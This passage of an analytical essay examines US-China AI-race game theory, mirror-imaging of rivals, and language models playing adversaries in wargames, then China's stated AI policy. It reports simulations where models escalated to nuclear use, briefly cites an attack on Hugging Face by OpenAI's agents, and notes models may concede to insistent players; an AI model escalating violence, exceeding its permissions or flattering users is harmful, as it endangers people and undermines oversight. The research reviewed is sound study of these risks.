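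The country that develops the technology first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, for the benefits of using the technology once it exists. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

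The last two columns below give illustrative numbers for a lower and a higher cost of catastrophe, with A set to 100, B to 20 and x to 0.3.

| This country | Other country | Expected payoff to this country | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 |
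| Baseline | Accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |

If the other country stays at the baseline, accelerating raises this country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the net gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, or 16 − c with these numbers. If the other country is already accelerating, both will incur c anyway, so this country gains 16 by accelerating too.

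When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each by staying at the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, the model becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do what it expects the other to do. It then has two stable outcomes, with both countries staying at the baseline or both accelerating.

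Both countries in the model have identical payoffs, the same information, and the same view of the benefits and risks. These assumptions closely match the definition of mirror-imaging, except that Abraham and colleagues adopt them openly to keep the model simple. They call the model "mathematically neutral" and it favours neither country, but giving both governments the same preferences is not a neutral way to describe the United States and China. They acknowledge this by listing unequal payoffs and private information among the changes that future work could make.

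Suppose being first is worth only 50 to China, because it mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, while the other numbers stay the same and c is 10. If the United States held back, China would also hold back, because it would get 35 by doing so and only 31 by accelerating. But the United States still values being first at 100 and accelerates whatever China does. China then does better by accelerating too (25 instead of 19), so the two countries race, as they do in the version with equal payoffs.

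An American watching this race would see a China that behaves just as an ambitious China would, and might conclude that Beijing had wanted a race all along. The conclusion would matter for policy. With equal payoffs, China would take advantage of American restraint, but with the unequal ones it would match it. The outcome alone cannot show which model is right. (The error could also run the other way. If being first is worth more to China than to the United States, an American who assumes equal payoffs may trust it too much.)

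The equal treatment may distort the American side too. In the model, each government sets a national strategy and its companies follow it. That looks more like China in Intelligence Rising, where the company and the state planned together, than the United States in that game, where companies broke treaties they had signed and kept secrets from Washington.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. This makes holding back easier to sustain if steady development yields more in the meantime than accelerating alone. With the illustrative numbers and a cost of 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than holding back when AGI arrives. If the chance of that is 10% a round, steady development has to yield about 0.7 more a round than accelerating alone to make up for it.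 If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. Here again, a China that cared mostly about everyday uses of AI might be willing to hold back for longer than an American government that cared mostly about being first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the highest economic growth but each side's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. Because this is also a prisoner's dilemma, both governments must rank the outcomes in the same order, even if the sizes of their payoffs differ. From best to worst, the outcomes are sabotaging alone, cooperating, sabotaging each other, and being the only victim.

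Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repetition harms cooperation in his model, whereas for Abraham and colleagues it can help under the right conditions. Conditions that could support cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading appear only when Root includes growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control. In his model, Beijing reaches an agreement because it shares a danger with Washington, and this result doesn't depend on any difference between the two governments' aims.

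### The case for a stag hunt

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, reject the idea of a race altogether. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can have and that neither can easily keep from the other. They think AI models are nearly the reverse. A company can shut out users, as OpenAI did with those in China, but one country's use of a model doesn't stop another's. Anyone can download and run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released.

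Babic and Wong compare AI instead to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can each catch a rabbit alone, but catching a stag takes all of them. Each hunter does best by doing what the others do, so hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are both stable, though everyone prefers the stag. In their version, the stag for the United States and China is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating, or using AI recklessly in a war, and partly the gain from developing AI commercially to both countries' advantage.

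This works better for chatbots than for military power. Two countries can use the same AI model, but only one can have a decisive lead over the other, and the first-mover advantage in RAND's models includes such a lead. Whether a situation is a stag hunt also depends on how the players rank the outcomes. A government that values the lead highly enough will pursue it instead of cooperating, even if the technology is easy to share.

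RAND's model can produce a stag hunt. When c was 20 in the example above, each country liked mutual restraint best, then accelerating alone, then a race, and holding back alone least, which is the order of preferences in Rousseau's story. Babic and Wong can therefore accept the mathematics of Abraham and colleagues and dispute only the size of the payoffs. They think cooperation is worth more, or a lead worth less, than a prisoner's dilemma requires. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Restraint cannot be rational in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so their argument must depend on different payoffs or repeated play.

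The stag hunt also gives the two governments the same preferences. An optimist who assumes Beijing must want mutual cooperation, because any sensible government would, is reasoning the same way as a pessimist who assumes it must want to win. Neither model contains evidence about China.

### What a wrong guess about the rival costs

A smaller example shows when such an error would change a government's decision. Each side either races or restrains itself, and scores the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). An ambitious government gives its highest score to racing alone, while a cautious one gives it to restraint by both sides.

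| Outcome for this government | Ambitious | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. An ambitious government can expect 4p + 2(1 − p) from racing and 3p + (1 − p) from restraint. Racing is always one point better, so this government races whatever it believes about its rival. The American government in the AI Futures Project's Optimal China session was in roughly this position, since it expected to win by carrying on.

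If a cautious government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, it can expect a payoff of 4p + (1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. These are equal when p is one half, so it should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Suppose that Washington is cautious and assumes that Beijing is too. The real chance of Chinese restraint is 30%, but American officials put it at 80%, so they hold back. They expect an average score of 3.4 but get 1.9, when racing would have averaged 2.3. If they instead put the chance at 30% when it is really 80%, they race and average 2.8, when holding back would have averaged 3.4. Racing also gives Beijing a reason to race next time.

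A mistaken estimate of the chance that the rival will restrain itself changes the decision only when it crosses the threshold for restraint, so many errors make no difference. Officials who put the chance at 60% when it is really 90% still restrain themselves, and those who put it at 40% when it is really 10% still race. The threshold depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If restraining alone would be a disaster, scored at −10 instead of 1, a cautious government would need to be about 92% sure of its rival. Officials who were 95% sure would restrain themselves, but a slightly more suspicious group at 90% would race, so even a small amount of caricature could start a race that neither side wanted.

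A government that attributes its own preferences to its rival will make only one of the two serious mistakes. A cautious government will trust the rival too much, while an ambitious one will expect ambition but would have raced anyway. If a cautious government overestimates its rival's ambition, there must be another reason. It might be caricaturing the rival, or its officials might see their own country's labs openly trying to build AGI and assume that Beijing is doing the same. The second error would still be mirror-imaging, but based on the country's companies rather than its government. A briefing like the one in Two Moonshots could have a similar effect on the players' estimate of p.

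To estimate p, Washington must judge both Beijing's preferences and what Beijing expects of the United States, because even a cautious China will race if it expects the Americans to. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing is cautious, but thinks that a cautious Beijing would trust the United States enough to hold back only 60% of the time. If an ambitious Beijing always races, p is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and Washington should race. An official who used only the 80% figure would have chosen restraint. Kent's estimators made a similar mistake over Cuba when they assumed that Khrushchev understood the American mood.

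Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification for this reason. In all their models, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so inspections that let each side prove its restraint can keep both from racing. In the small example, an enforceable agreement would help even an ambitious government, because it would replace a race, worth 2, with mutual restraint, worth 3. Such a government races whatever it believes about Beijing, but it will propose an agreement only if it thinks Beijing might accept.

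## AI models as the adversary

A payoff table describes a rival government with a handful of numbers. In the 1980s RAND built a more lifelike model for the Pentagon, an automated wargame in which a computer program could play any team. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent made them for the United States, and other programs handled third countries and the fighting. The agents followed rules about what to do if, say, an offensive stalled or the other side used a nuclear weapon. RAND's analysts wrote these rules in a programming language close enough to English that a specialist on the Soviet Union could read them and object to any that seemed wrong.

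The analysts wrote more than one version of the Soviet leadership, which they called "Ivans", and of the American leadership, which they called "Sams". One Ivan took risks readily, while another was cautious and feared escalation. Each Ivan had its own picture of the Americans, which could be wrong. Before choosing a move, the Red Agent could use that picture to simulate the American response, and it would act on the result even if the Blue Agent was about to do something else. Kent's estimators had not allowed for the Soviets misjudging the American response over Cuba.

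Nobody knew which Ivan was closest to the real leadership, so the idea was to test American strategies against several. If a show of force made one Ivan back down and another strike first, planners could see which belief about Soviet leaders their strategy depended on. Paul Davis, who directed much of this work, and P. J. E. Stan applied the approach to nuclear crises in the RAND report *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (1984).

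Americans had written every version of Ivan, so a mistake they all shared would appear in every run. But the rules were written down, so someone could find the mistake. With a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, an organiser can write a role brief in an afternoon, and the model will respond to any move a player invents, but nobody can read the rules that produce its responses.

Doubts about computer players predate language models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 argument that computer-simulated crises may mislead policymakers because they cannot capture the complexity of real ones. It also cites historical research by Emery, who found that computer-assisted wargames led to more rational play and more use of nuclear weapons.

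### ChatGPT as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia, and fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran the game, having earlier compared human and AI versions of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

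The organisers used an unmodified ChatGPT 4.0 and wrote their view of Russia into its instructions. These listed Russia's priorities and gave each institution a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime. A penalty for escalation averaged three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The weights shifted slightly during play. For example, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. Each turn, the model had to combine all this into a single national decision, with a short rationale and one line on each institution's view. A gamemaster checked its answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

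Wolfe wanted to know whether the AI could pursue coherent aims over five turns, combine military and non-military means, respect limits on escalation, and behave in ways that specialists would recognise as Russian. The attachés and four Russia experts who had not played gave their opinions afterwards.

The AI did well on the first three. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the argument in public. The reviewers recognised this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action from real Russian conduct.

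The AI also kept every move below the threshold of open conflict, but it would have been penalized for crossing it, so its restraint is mostly evidence that it followed its instructions.

### Too rational, or rational in the wrong way

The reviewers' main complaint was that this Russia was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin contact another leader directly, and never reacted out of proportion. One expert called it logical and measured. It also ran too smoothly, with no supply problems, no corruption, and nobody lying to a superior. Wolfe blames the escalation penalty, the lack of any description of Putin's personality, and the tendency of language models to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers.

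This AI behaves like a Western rational actor, as did the Soviet decision-maker Smith found in the American estimates on Cuba. ChatGPT has no country of its own to project onto Moscow, but its output still looks very much like mirror-imaging.

Wolfe proposes adding a profile of the leader, with personal triggers and a sharp rise in risk-taking after a humiliation. This might well improve the portrayal, but an AI told that Putin lashes out when humiliated will do so in the game, and players might take its behaviour as evidence that the specialists' theory of Putin is right. If the specialists are wrong, the organisers will have replaced mirror-imaging with caricature. RAND's answer would be to write two or three versions of Putin and see which of NATO's choices work against all of them.

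Participants also noticed that Russia kept up much the same pressure whatever NATO did. An adjustment of 0.1 was too small to change its behaviour. This is a worse fault than excessive logic, because players in a wargame want to find out how the adversary responds to their choices. If Russia reacts the same way to a boarding and a protest note, the NATO players have no reason to prefer one to the other.

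The AI also made simpler errors. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime convention that does not provide for one. The Latvian attaché caught the second error during play.

The institute ran the game once and had no human red cell for comparison. The reviewers judged plausibility, and anyone who knows that a computer is playing may be quick to find its moves logical. Organisers could ask specialists to rate transcripts from AI and human red cells without telling them which is which.

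### Personas in the CIA's games

Snow Globe is a system that uses language models to play open-ended wargames. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies, built it and has designed games with the CIA. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that the system can play allies or adversaries, invent new events and adjudicate. It had a smaller role in the first joint game with the CIA, in April 2025, when it provided AI assistants to six people working out a response to a crisis among fictional countries. Each assistant had a particular temperament, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Tactician".

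The game therefore did not test an AI adversary, but it did provide some evidence about keeping a model in character. The assistants differed as intended. The Aggressor gave a long list of military options when a player asked, and the Tactician stressed short-term matters unprompted. The assistants ran on GPT-4o. In earlier tests, the team had used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, whose answers often drifted towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less.

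Small models can run on an organisation's own computers, which is useful when a scenario is secret. But an organiser who used one to play Beijing might conclude that China was surprisingly open to talks, when the model would have portrayed any country that way.

Brennan and her colleagues have also created personas of historical foreign leaders from public sources such as Wikipedia. An encyclopaedia can describe a leader's politics and style, but it seldom records what advisers were telling the leader in a given week. The researchers consider a model's tendency to make things up useful in a wargame, because the model can fill in a fictional country from a few lines of background. When the country is real, the same tendency produces errors, such as invented gas exports to Poland.

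Everyone who answered a survey after the April game agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but how accurate an assistant seems is a poor measure of role fidelity. Presumably only four of the six participants answered, since the article also says that three-quarters found the assistants helpful, which is impossible with six people.

### Models in the experts' seats

Lamparth and colleagues made an early direct comparison of models and people, using the Hoover game about an AI-enabled weapon near Taiwan. The models played the same American role as the experts, so no AI played China in this study either. A single model wrote the conversation of a six-person team, then chose from the same 21 actions as the human teams. Each model played 80 games in each configuration.

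| | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after aggression in move one | Aggressive in move two after calming things in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, resembled people most closely by the first measure, which gives every action equal importance. But it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels, and it fired more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to its instructions, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. A model can therefore resemble people on most decisions but differ on whether to open fire, which could start a war. GPT-4 came closest to the experts in how much an initial attempt to calm things down affected its later choices.

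In the simulated discussions, team members made short statements and almost always agreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and his colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices.

The most important result for role play is that changing the simulated players' age, gender or profession made no significant difference, and neither did describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". If the same is true of an AI Politburo, an organiser could write a hawkish brief and a cautious one, run each a hundred times, and find that China behaves the same way in both. The organiser might take this as strong evidence about China's situation, when the briefs had not affected the model's decisions.

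Snow Globe's personas did behave differently. Each of its assistants played one character, whereas Lamparth's models had to write six at once. Recommending something in character may also be easier than making a different decision. Lamparth and colleagues leave open whether models that each play one person would do better. All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but any organiser can run the test with extreme characters before a game with little effort.

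### Where the escalation comes from

Models playing countries have often been warlike. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran invented countries such as Green and Orange. They tended to build up arms and seek conflict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London put newer models through 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one,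 and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

Payne also asked whether models mirror-image, projecting their own reasoning onto opponents. The models wrote at length about what their opponents believed and how they would read signals. But every opponent was a language model, and in three games it was a copy of the same model. A model is right to assume that a copy of itself reasons the same way. Predicting such opponents well is not evidence that a model could portray a foreign government.

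Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Models learn the public version. If this is right, AI leaders will be caricatures, just as Beijing would be if the player portraying it knew only its official statements.

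In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In the first version, each side set its own aims, and they avoided war after some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. In the second, one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

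League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Payne's own results suggest that the scenario and the model both matter. Against the other two models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Because the deadline affected the two models in opposite directions, neither the scenario nor a general tendency to escalate can explain the pattern alone. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discuss why models escalate when the stakes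 become open-ended. This seems to be the opposite of what League and Dawson saw, though "open-ended" can describe a game's stakes, length or choice of moves.

An innocent-looking line in a role brief can therefore be dangerous. "Beijing seeks to resolve the Taiwan question on its terms" sounds neutral, and many China specialists would accept it, but in League and Dawson's game a similar sentence was apparently enough to cause a nuclear war. Wolfe recommends giving the AI a clear strategic objective from the start, because the AI playing Russia in her game seemed to drift. Organisers who take that advice should also run the game without the objective, to see how much of the adversary's aggression comes from it.

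### Whose China does a model play?

A Western organiser who asks a language model to play China may get a Western picture of China, because the model learned about the country from text, and most of the English text on how Chinese leaders think comes from people outside the leadership. That text includes reports of wargames in which China opens with a surprise strike, and scenarios such as *AI 2027* in which Chinese spies steal an American model.

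Sometimes a model seems to fall back on a reasonable official who could come from anywhere, as in the Arctic game, and sometimes on the best-known story, so its picture of an adversary need not be a simple average. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. Similarly, a model playing Beijing might invade Taiwan because Beijing does so in so many scenarios.

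The language of the instructions may also matter. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that when a government controls its country's press, models give answers more favourable to that government if prompted in the country's language. Waight's team did not study strategic decisions, but an organiser who briefs the AI in Chinese for authenticity may get a portrayal of Beijing closer to the one in China's official media. That could correct a hostile Western stereotype or replace it with the government's flattering account of itself. Neither portrayal can draw on what Chinese leaders say in private.

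Using a Chinese model is no simple solution. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical AI agents chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute to the group. Agents based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never cooperated, while those based on DeepSeek, another Chinese model, cooperated 64% of the time. Among the American models, Claude always cooperated and Grok cooperated 16% of the time. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated in every round. The two games were different and none of the agents was playing a country, but a reader looking for a "Chinese" style of play would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two papers.

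*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a larger attempt to separate such influences, using a bargaining game over the sovereignty of Greenland. The researchers planned 3,840 games with eight models in three languages but did not complete the experiment at full scale. They warn that the preferences they inferred should be read as those of a model with a particular role prompt, "not as a property of any state." They also want policy students or experts to play the same game with the same prompts, so that others can compare their choices with the models'.

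The equivalent test for Beijing would not be expensive. An organiser could take three briefs by specialists who disagree about China and give each to two American and two Chinese models, in English and in Chinese. With 25 runs of each combination, that makes 600 games. If China's behaviour varied mainly with the brief, the models would at least be responding to the specialists' ideas. If it varied mainly with the model, the results would mostly reflect differences between AI products. A further set of runs could rename the country "Midistan" to test whether the name affects how the models play it. Human players would have to return on another day to replay the game, and they would remember the first one.

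Even a result that held across all 600 games could be wrong, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Consistency across the games would show that the models portray China similarly.

### Role collapse

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, names "role collapse" as one of five ways wargames with language models can fail. The phrase suggests that roles that should be separate become mixed. Open-ended games are especially vulnerable because, as Matlin points out, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the simulated world.

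Suppose one model plays Beijing, Washington and the white cell. As Beijing, it decides that a blockade of Taiwan will succeed. As the white cell, it rules that the blockade is succeeding, and as Washington it gives way. The three judgements agree and appear independent, but the same model made them all. Human facilitators' rulings also reflect their own picture of China, as they did in Intelligence Rising, but a player could object. Organisers can reduce the problem by using different models for the players and leaving adjudication to people.

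A model can also play different characters alike, as with Lamparth's pacifists and sociopaths, or give a character knowledge that only the model has. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines the second problem. Game software usually gives the model playing a character a record of the whole situation, so the model sees more than its character does. The researchers tested 11 models that anyone can download. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character knew, but most of their replies still used information the character could not have. Asking a model to write the character's lines as an author, instead of speaking as the character, helped little.

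This is a literal form of mirror-imaging about information. An AI Khrushchev that has the American cabinet's deliberations in its instructions will probably act on them, even if the organiser adds that Khrushchev has not seen them. The remedy is to leave them out. RAND's Red Agent could act on a false picture of the Americans because its programmers had supplied one. An organiser can do the same for a model playing China by giving it only the reports that would reach Beijing, including the mistaken ones.

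What a model learned in training is harder to remove. A model playing Moscow in 1962 has been trained on accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended. One playing Beijing has probably been trained on more American strategy papers than any Chinese official has read, which gives it the same unrealistic advantage as Sullivan's red cells.

### What an AI red cell is good for

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to open a centre in 2026 where AI agents would play staff advisers and enemy leaders, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025). Mather, who was working on the project, told SIGNAL Media that replicating the laboratory's own human players was hard enough, and that "the much harder question" was how well a model can replicate an adversary.

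The best argument for trying AI models as the adversary is the number of games they can play. League and Dawson expect hundreds in hours, while human players might manage dozens in months. If a model playing Beijing accepts an offer in seven of ten runs, the true rate for that model and brief could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. With 700 acceptances in 1,000 runs, the uncertainty is only about three percentage points either way. More runs also reveal rare outcomes, such as an offer of inspections that leads to an attack in one game in fifty.

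But the thousand runs measure how often the model accepts. If the real Chinese government would accept 30% of the time, the organiser's estimate is very precise but wrong. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. As with RAND's fixed briefings, an organiser learns more by varying the briefs and models than by repeating the same game.

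An AI is also free of the social pressure on a human red cell, so it will not hold back a move because a general might be annoyed. In the Arctic game, the AI playing Russia kept up its pressure so steadily that the attachés complained that it held back too little. However, AI companies train their models to help the person instructing them, so organisers should check whether an AI playing Beijing concedes a point merely because a player keeps insisting.

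Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model will ever play as a person does. People forget things and bring preferences and grudges to a game, sometimes including a grudge against the facilitator. A model has none of these traits and draws on more information than any expert. Cohen is right that real crises involve tired, forgetful and resentful people, but an American player's grudge against the facilitator doesn't reflect any grudge Xi Jinping holds, and it can distort the portrayal of him as badly as a model's lack of emotion does. Cohen also worries that models may break a game's rules or reveal its secrets, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An organiser can limit that risk by running the model offline and letting it submit only written moves.

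Panda and Reddie would keep people in the players' seats. They suggest that a model could help a human red cell think through the responses an adversary might make, or help the white cell judge an unusual move. That suits the evidence fairly well. Someone playing Beijing could ask for ten possible replies to an American offer and take one that would never have occurred to them, without trusting the model to know which is likeliest. (Three-quarters of those who answered Snow Globe's survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.)

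Matlin argues that no wargame involving language models should influence policy without a safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that it is safe to rely on the game for that purpose. For an AI red cell, the safety case should cover the brief, the exact model, the results of tests such as the one with pacifists and sociopaths, and every run, including those the organisers did not like. The command behind Millennium Challenge had to restart a huge exercise in front of everyone to get a more convenient enemy, but an organiser using an AI can delete the transcript and run the game again.

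## China's recorded AI policy beside the China of the games

An organiser can compare how a person or language model portrays Beijing with what the Chinese government has said and done about AI. That record grew quickly in 2026. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in May, September and November, and Chinese ministries drafted export controls on AI technology. Chinese companies could buy better American chips but placed few orders.

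Intelligence Rising provides the fullest portrait of China to compare with its recorded policy. Players mostly portrayed China as careful about AI safety, united with its technology company, steadier than the United States, and ready to attack a rival that was about to win.

### AGI, or AI in every factory

Specialists disagree about whether Chinese leaders are trying to build AGI or mainly want useful AI throughout the economy. The answer matters for a role brief because, in the version of RAND's model where being first was worth less to China, China matched American restraint instead of taking advantage of it.

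*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that China is racing determinedly toward AGI. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, and says the party-state now considers AGI both attainable and necessary. On this view, Beijing has combined AGI and wide adoption in a "single, state-directed project" rather than choosing between them. If so, widespread use of Chinese AI in hospitals, for example, would not be evidence that China has lost interest in AGI.

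The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading" and argues that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while China puts long-term development first. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly finds that Chinese developers compete in other ways and talk less about AGI. It notes exceptions, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu.

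Jamestown treats the statement by Eddie Wu, also known as Wu Yongming, as a sign of where the whole system is heading, while Brookings treats him as unusual. They disagree about whom Wu speaks for, so more quotations from him will not settle the question.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. In the American debate, AGI often means a turning point after which one country holds a lasting lead. A Western player whose brief says "China seeks AGI" will probably assume the American meaning, which is a form of mirror-imaging.

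The technical route may differ too. American labs hope for rapid gains from AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese approach in which an "embodied" system (one with a physical body) improves itself in a closed loop. If people in Beijing take that idea seriously, factory robots could be useful products and also advance AGI research, which would support Jamestown's claim that the two aims have merged.

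ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, considers policymakers, labs and investors separately. The heads of two leading companies plainly want AGI, but it is much less clear that policymakers share their urgency. Jamestown tracks policy documents alongside the behaviour of companies, which can reveal a direction but is less good at showing how urgently anyone is pursuing it. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario assumed such urgency.

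The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy until 2030, is another place to look for these aims. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), edited at Stanford, notes that the plan is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports. But China has had ambitions in high technology for decades, so an ambitious target in the plan need not be a response to American labs.

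American Affairs says Beijing undoubtedly wants to lead internationally in AI, but argues that China measures success differently. A brief could reasonably start there. Organisers could then vary how much China's leaders care about reaching AGI first, because specialists disagree about this.

### "Always under human control"

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reported that People's Daily, the party's newspaper, then called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation. The first official dialogue followed in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi told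 Trump that month that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that they should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

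The American account of Shenzhen was more specific. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI and not to let AI take major military action by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him calling this one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's account lists other things that both sides agreed to, but not this, and it attributes the sentence about human control to Xi alone.

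Even the name of the technology is uncertain. In September the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but in November Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence". Anyone writing a brief for Beijing should note when only the American side has reported a promise, even though Bessent may have described the private conversation correctly.

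"Human control" also covers more than a Western reader might expect. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said the measures would help to ensure "that AI remains under human control" (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The draft would ban the export of AI agents designed for national defence and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

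The draft also proposes banning the export of AI tools that create malicious software, which is easy to understand as a safety measure. Restricting a model because it leads the world looks more like protecting an advantage, but the ministry used the same phrase for the whole package. A player from the AI safety community may take "human control" to mean keeping AI systems from escaping their developers, while a Chinese official may be thinking at least as much about who gets those systems.

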